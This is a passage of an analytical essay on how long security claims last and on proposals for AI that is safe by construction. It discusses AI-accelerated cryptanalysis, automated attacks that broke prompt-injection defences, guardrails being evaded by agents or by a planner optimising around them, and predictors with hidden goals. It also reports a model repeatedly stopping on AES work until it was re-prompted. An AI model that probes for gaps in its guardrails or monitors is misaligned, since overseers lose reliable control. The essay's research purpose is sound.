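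Expert-hours are a better measure than calendar time, but few researchers record them, especially when an attack fails. The UK AI Security Institute does report how many hours its experts need to jailbreak a model. Even expert-hours vary in value, because a researcher who knows the right theorem can achieve more in an hour than someone who doesn't can in a year. This is probably why SIKE was broken so suddenly. A defender who cites a system's survival as evidence of its security should at least say who attacked it, for how long and with what access.

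### Whether AI shortens these times

AI models can affect both parts of the hazard rate. They lower the cost of each hour spent attacking a system, and they may make each hour more productive. Evidence from 2026 shows both effects, but often not separately.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that later found the attack on HAWK. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months). This matters for sandboxes because it shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use.

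The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations securing their software, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that several AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

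The cause makes little difference to a company that relies on the software, since a flaw comes to light sooner either way. Other measurements also suggest rapid change. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace.

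Cryptography offers more direct evidence of how long claims last. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model's 60-hour attack. Anthropic says the person supervising the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Several copies of the model worked together, so the 60 hours are not comparable to 60 hours of one expert's time. The cost of about $100,000 is probably a better measure of effort.

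The same model sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, which has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher remains unbroken. At first the model kept stopping, giving as its reason that AES was the most studied cipher of its kind and had no easy weaknesses left to find. It made progress only after the researchers repeatedly prompted it to look for new ideas. If human experts give up for the same reason, a reputation for security may discourage attacks and keep the measured hazard rate low.

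The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. Checking may therefore become the slowest step for theoretical attacks. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

Two announcements suggest that more breaks are coming. On 30 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026), Anthropic announced a new theoretical method, not yet usable in practice, for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their unreleased models had separately found other weaknesses in such problems. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the companies saw no immediate threat to the public but now planned to replace their own encryption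 in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later. Such an announcement ends the measured lifetime of a system's security claim only if it shows that attacking the system takes less work than its designers promised.

The evidence on machine-learning defences is older. In 2025 an automated search got past most of the prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, while AI agents in a separate benchmark broke only about a fifth of published image defences. Many such defences already failed within months of publication, so AI has less room to shorten that time. AI may make a larger difference for the many defences that no expert has had time to attack.

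Past survival times are a poor guide to the next few years. NIST's hazard rate of 0.06 per year describes systems that human experts attacked between 2019 and 2023. If AI multiplied effective attack effort by ten and the chance of success per hour stayed the same, the rate would rise to 0.6, and a system's chance of lasting another year would fall from 94% to 55%. The rate probably wouldn't stay that high for long, because attackers would soon use up the easier flaws.

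Systems that survived such a wave would deserve more trust than today's survivors. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), calls this a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, since the world is choosing new encryption standards anyway. Designers can also use the same models to test their systems before publishing. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quotes the CryptanalysisBench team, which offers its benchmark partly as a way to test new systems before anyone relies on them. If designers do this routinely, many weak claims will fail before publication, and published claims could last longer even as attackers improve.

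## What the record implies for AI designs said to be safe by construction

Some researchers propose building powerful AI systems whose design would keep them from doing great harm, such as deceiving the people who run them or helping someone release a virus. Much of what they propose doesn't exist yet, so nobody can attack it. The best evidence on how it might fail comes from guarantees that people have already attacked, and researchers disagree about how far that evidence applies to these proposals.

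### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the output meets the specification, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Either result depends on the world model being right.

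Suppose an AI writes control programs for an electricity grid. The world model describes how the grid's frequency responds to supply and demand, including how uncertain both are. The specification might require the chance of the frequency leaving a safe band within the next hour to stay below one in a million. The AI must supply a proof with each program, and a small trusted checker, or gatekeeper, lets the program run only if the proof is valid. The engineers don't have to trust the AI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

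Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The weakest world models are trained simulators that nobody can inspect, and the strongest include models that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. Only the top three of the eleven levels of verifier give strong guarantees. With the lowest of those three, users can at least see how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

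They also give a formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the error allowed at each step, is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. One remedy is to approve the system only for short periods. Another is to run a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches control to a simpler backup system when they diverge.

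The main attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, dropped a plan in November 2025 to fund specialised AI models for the work, because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that it has moved £18 million from that plan into tools for modelling and proof, and thinks timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027. World models that are learned from data and can be formally checked are still mostly a goal, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt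 Reliably* (2026) presents them as a "vision".

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and called it "trustworthy and safe by design". One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an AI agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

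In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a formal case for the predictor's safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The case relies on two features of the predictor's training. First, a sentence in the training text such as "this drug is harmless" becomes a record that a particular author wrote it on a particular date, and the system has to estimate whether the claim itself is true. This should teach it to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it has no incentive to steer events.

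Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting weights are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. However training spreads the predictors across the bands,

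P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, which Bengio and his co-authors argue but do not prove.

Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Suppose a harmful plan needs 40 particular wrong answers, and a random predictor gives each of them half the time. If the answers are independent, about one predictor in a trillion gives all 40. But a network with one general bias, such as underrating harms that develop slowly, might give all 40. The co-authors consider a version of this problem in which a hidden goal inside the network coordinates the errors. They answer that such errors would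 either worsen the predictor's training score or show up in the explanations it has to give. They concede that some of the network's knowledge might never appear in its explanations.

The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The method for rewriting the training text exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is more cautious. It describes the case as "resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

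### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wants AI systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", as the slides of a talk by LeCun (2024) put it. Before acting, such a system would use a world model to predict the outcome s(a) of each possible plan a. It would then choose the plan that minimises

T(s(a)) + G(s(a)),

where T is low if the outcome completes the task and G is high if it violates one of the built-in guardrails. For a kitchen robot, G might rise steeply whenever the predicted outcome has a person close to a moving knife. The robot would then choose a slower route around the person without anyone having trained it on that situation.

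In an April 2026 talk, LeCun said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects guardrails to make AI safe by construction, and that he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made low. *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reports that he has left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models. The safety claim assumes that the world model predicts the harm and that G detects it. The comparison with aircraft supports the claim only loosely, because aircraft became safe through decades of accident investigations.

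### Gradient routing

The fourth proposal is a training method that controls where in a network a capability develops. Normally the gradient from each training example adjusts weights throughout the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes multiplying parts of that gradient by a mask, usually made of ones and zeros, so that a given example changes only a chosen region. A developer could confine what the model learns from papers on dangerous viruses to one region, then delete that region before releasing the model.

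RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activations, left the knowledge in the weights. Gradient routing is meant to confine such knowledge to one part of the network from the start of training. The masked examples cause no direct updates to the rest of the network. But the rest can still learn from a virus paper that somebody forgot to label, or infer the knowledge from permitted material, and only tests can show how much it has learned.

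The proposals differ in what supports them:

| Proposal | What has to be true | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The world model covers the relevant effects and the specification rules out the serious harms | A proof about a model, plus an argument that the model fits the world |
| Scientist AI | Dangerous predictors are rare and training doesn't favour them | An argument containing a proved bound |
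| Objective-driven AI | The system foresees harm and its guardrails recognise it | An argument |
| Gradient routing | The labels catch the dangerous material and the rest of the network doesn't learn it another way | Tests |

### Dickson's critique of formal verification

Guaranteed Safe AI is the most ambitious use of proof and has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced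 the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson answers that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a valid proof about a DNA-making machine wouldn't establish that the machine a buyer has is the one described in the proof.

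Supporters replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than theirs. Martinez Suñe pointed out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. For viruses, Ammann suggests rejecting every sequence with a protein that might help the virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body.

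The virus test answers Dickson's point about simulation well, but it also shows how much depends on the specification. It checks only for infection, so a sequence that encodes a poison would pass. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, proposed something simpler in the comments on Ammann's reply. A board of experts would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. That is much more realistic to prove because the proof no longer involves biology, but the experts still have to get the biology right when they write the list.

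A participant in the discussion of Dickson's article doubted that anyone could write a complete specification even for software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way every other system might break. Omohundro's answer is to design the surrounding systems so that engineers can verify them too, which could take a very long time.

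Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. One sceptic, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that its supporters cite narrow systems to argue that it is feasible but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right about general assistants, and Ammann has the better case for narrow systems.

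### Cheaper proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs well before it helped with models and specifications, and the part about proofs has come true. In 2026 AI models write long proofs that a computer can check, including proofs of famous open problems. This removes one of the main obstacles to verified software, the amount of expert labour it takes. Dalrymple also told ARIA that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the program has to be right in every case, not just the tested ones.

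A checked proof still shows only that the program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof of this would pass any checker. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot in a one-line specification, but a specification for "causes no serious harm" would be far longer, and an AI searching for the easiest program to prove correct would tend to find any gaps in it.

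Ammann makes the same point about the UK programme, writing that as proofs become more common, people's trust rests more on the specifications and assumptions, which are what they need to check. The failures of differential privacy and certified robustness support this, since the theorems held and the failures came from the arithmetic, the code and what the theorems left out. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that the law should forbid human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds, much as it forbids selling drugs without them. Regulators enforcing such a law would have to judge the specification behind each bound, and a proof would not help them do that, however easy it was to produce.

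### The case for applying the security record

A defence usually breaks because somebody searches for its weak points. AI systems search too, even if nobody intends harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure can track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Bengio and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that a capable system could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions as it plans.

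LeCun's objective-driven system, for example, adjusts its plan until the task cost and the guardrail cost are low, much as an attacker adjusts a picture until an image classifier gets it wrong. Suppose the guardrails wrongly approve one harmful plan in 1,000. If the system considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrails' mistakes are independent, they have a 63% chance of approving at least one. The system will choose that plan if it would do the task better than any safe plan. A more capable system considers more plans, so the same guardrails become less reliable.

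The designs also depend on assumptions like those that have failed before. A world model can omit an effect, as the proofs about Laplace noise omitted rounding. Deleting one region of a network removes the knowledge only if it isn't also stored elsewhere, an assumption that was false for the unlearning methods of 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

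The third argument is that developers might be unable to recover from a failure. When somebody broke a sandbox, its developers patched it, and most customers came to no harm. Bengio and colleagues fear that losing control of a powerful AI could be irreversible. If so, developers would have no chance to fix a design that failed, whereas ordinary engineering counts a design that fails once and then improves as a success. Omohundro adds that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness, and the AI-found attack on HAWK gives that view some support.

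### The case against

The most important objection is that a trained model isn't necessarily an adversary, whereas Carlini was trying to break Sabre. According to Bengio and colleagues, a training process that never rewards real-world consequences would not favor the rare predictors that would do harm, so a dangerous one could arise only by accident. If they are right, the risk should be compared with accident rates, and a very rare flaw hardly matters.

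This argument is sound for a predictor that answers its owner's questions, but much weaker for the use LawZero has in mind first. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes that use as a guardrail attached to other companies' models. An agent under pressure to finish its task will try one action after another, and the actions that get through will include those whose danger the guardrail underestimates, even if the predictor is perfectly honest. Since the theorem excludes hostile queries, the record of filters for language models, which adaptive attackers have mostly got past, is a better guide to this use.

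Another objection is that researchers count a defence as broken after failures that would do little damage. One misclassified photograph is enough to show that a classifier isn't robust, but a catastrophe might take many errors in a row, with chances to notice and intervene using monitors and backup systems. This objection works for harms that build up slowly, but not for something like the release of a single recipe for a pathogen. Bengio and his co-authors restrict their argument to harms that one ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause.

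Another objection is that most of the broken defences had never faced a serious test before publication, so the record shows how badly untested designs perform and is weak evidence about designs that experts have attacked for years. Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. However, bridges don't usually face adversaries searching for the weakest one, and engineers learned a good deal from the collapses. The new proposals have also had even less testing than the defences that failed, so the objection applies to them too.

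LeCun would reject part of the premise, since Fortune reports that he doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. If failures stay small and repairable, a design can improve the way aircraft did. So the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is as well as how reliable guarantees are. The security record is most relevant where something is searching for gaps, such as a hostile user, an agent facing a guardrail or a planner working around its own guardrail. It is less useful for predicting accidents in a system that nobody is trying to defeat.

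### What surviving an attack is worth

People who accept the record as a starting point can still change their minds as a design survives attacks. Suppose a new claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is within the range that earlier counts suggest for claims supported only by tests. Suppose also that if there is a flaw, each serious attempt to break the design has a 50% chance of finding it, independently of the others. A sound design survives every attempt. A flawed one survives k attempts with probability ½ᵏ, so by Bayes' rule the chance that a surviving claim is true is

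0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × ½ᵏ).

The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 9, or 10%, and double each time a competent attacker makes an independent attempt to break it and fails. After three failed attempts the odds are 8 to 9, or 47%, and after six they are 64 to 9, or 88%. A single successful attack would reduce the chance to zero.

Surviving attempts to break a design is strong evidence of safety only if the attempts are serious. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of finding an existing flaw, surviving six would raise the chance that the design is sound from 10% to just 13%. Standard attacks that a designer runs without adapting them to the defence therefore add little evidence.

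Independence between attempts matters even more, because attackers read the same papers and often try the same ideas. Suppose some flaws are invisible to every team because finding them requires an idea nobody has had yet, as was true of SIKE's flaw for eleven years. In the table, each attempt's overall chance of finding a flaw stays at 50%, so when more flaws are hidden, teams are better at finding the visible ones.

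| Attempts survived | All attempts independent | 20% of flaws hidden from everyone | 40% of flaws hidden from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| 6 | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | At most 36% | At most 22% |

With 40% of flaws hidden from teams that use the same method, the second and later attempts add almost nothing, because if the first competent team found no flaw, the rest probably won't either, whether or not one exists. The chance that the design has no flaw can never exceed 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 22%, however many similar teams try. A team with a different method adds much more than another team with the same one. For a design like Scientist AI, one group could look for hidden goals inside the network, another could attack the guardrail from outside, and a third could check the code that rewrites the training data.

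Few of the proposals can produce this kind of evidence yet, though some verified software has. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard. That is evidence for verified software with a clear specification, and it raises the chance that the narrower parts of Guaranteed Safe AI will work. It is very weak evidence about a world model that has to include human behaviour. LawZero's research page still describes Scientist AI as under development, and until outsiders can attack a working version, the estimate of its safety should stay close to the initial one.
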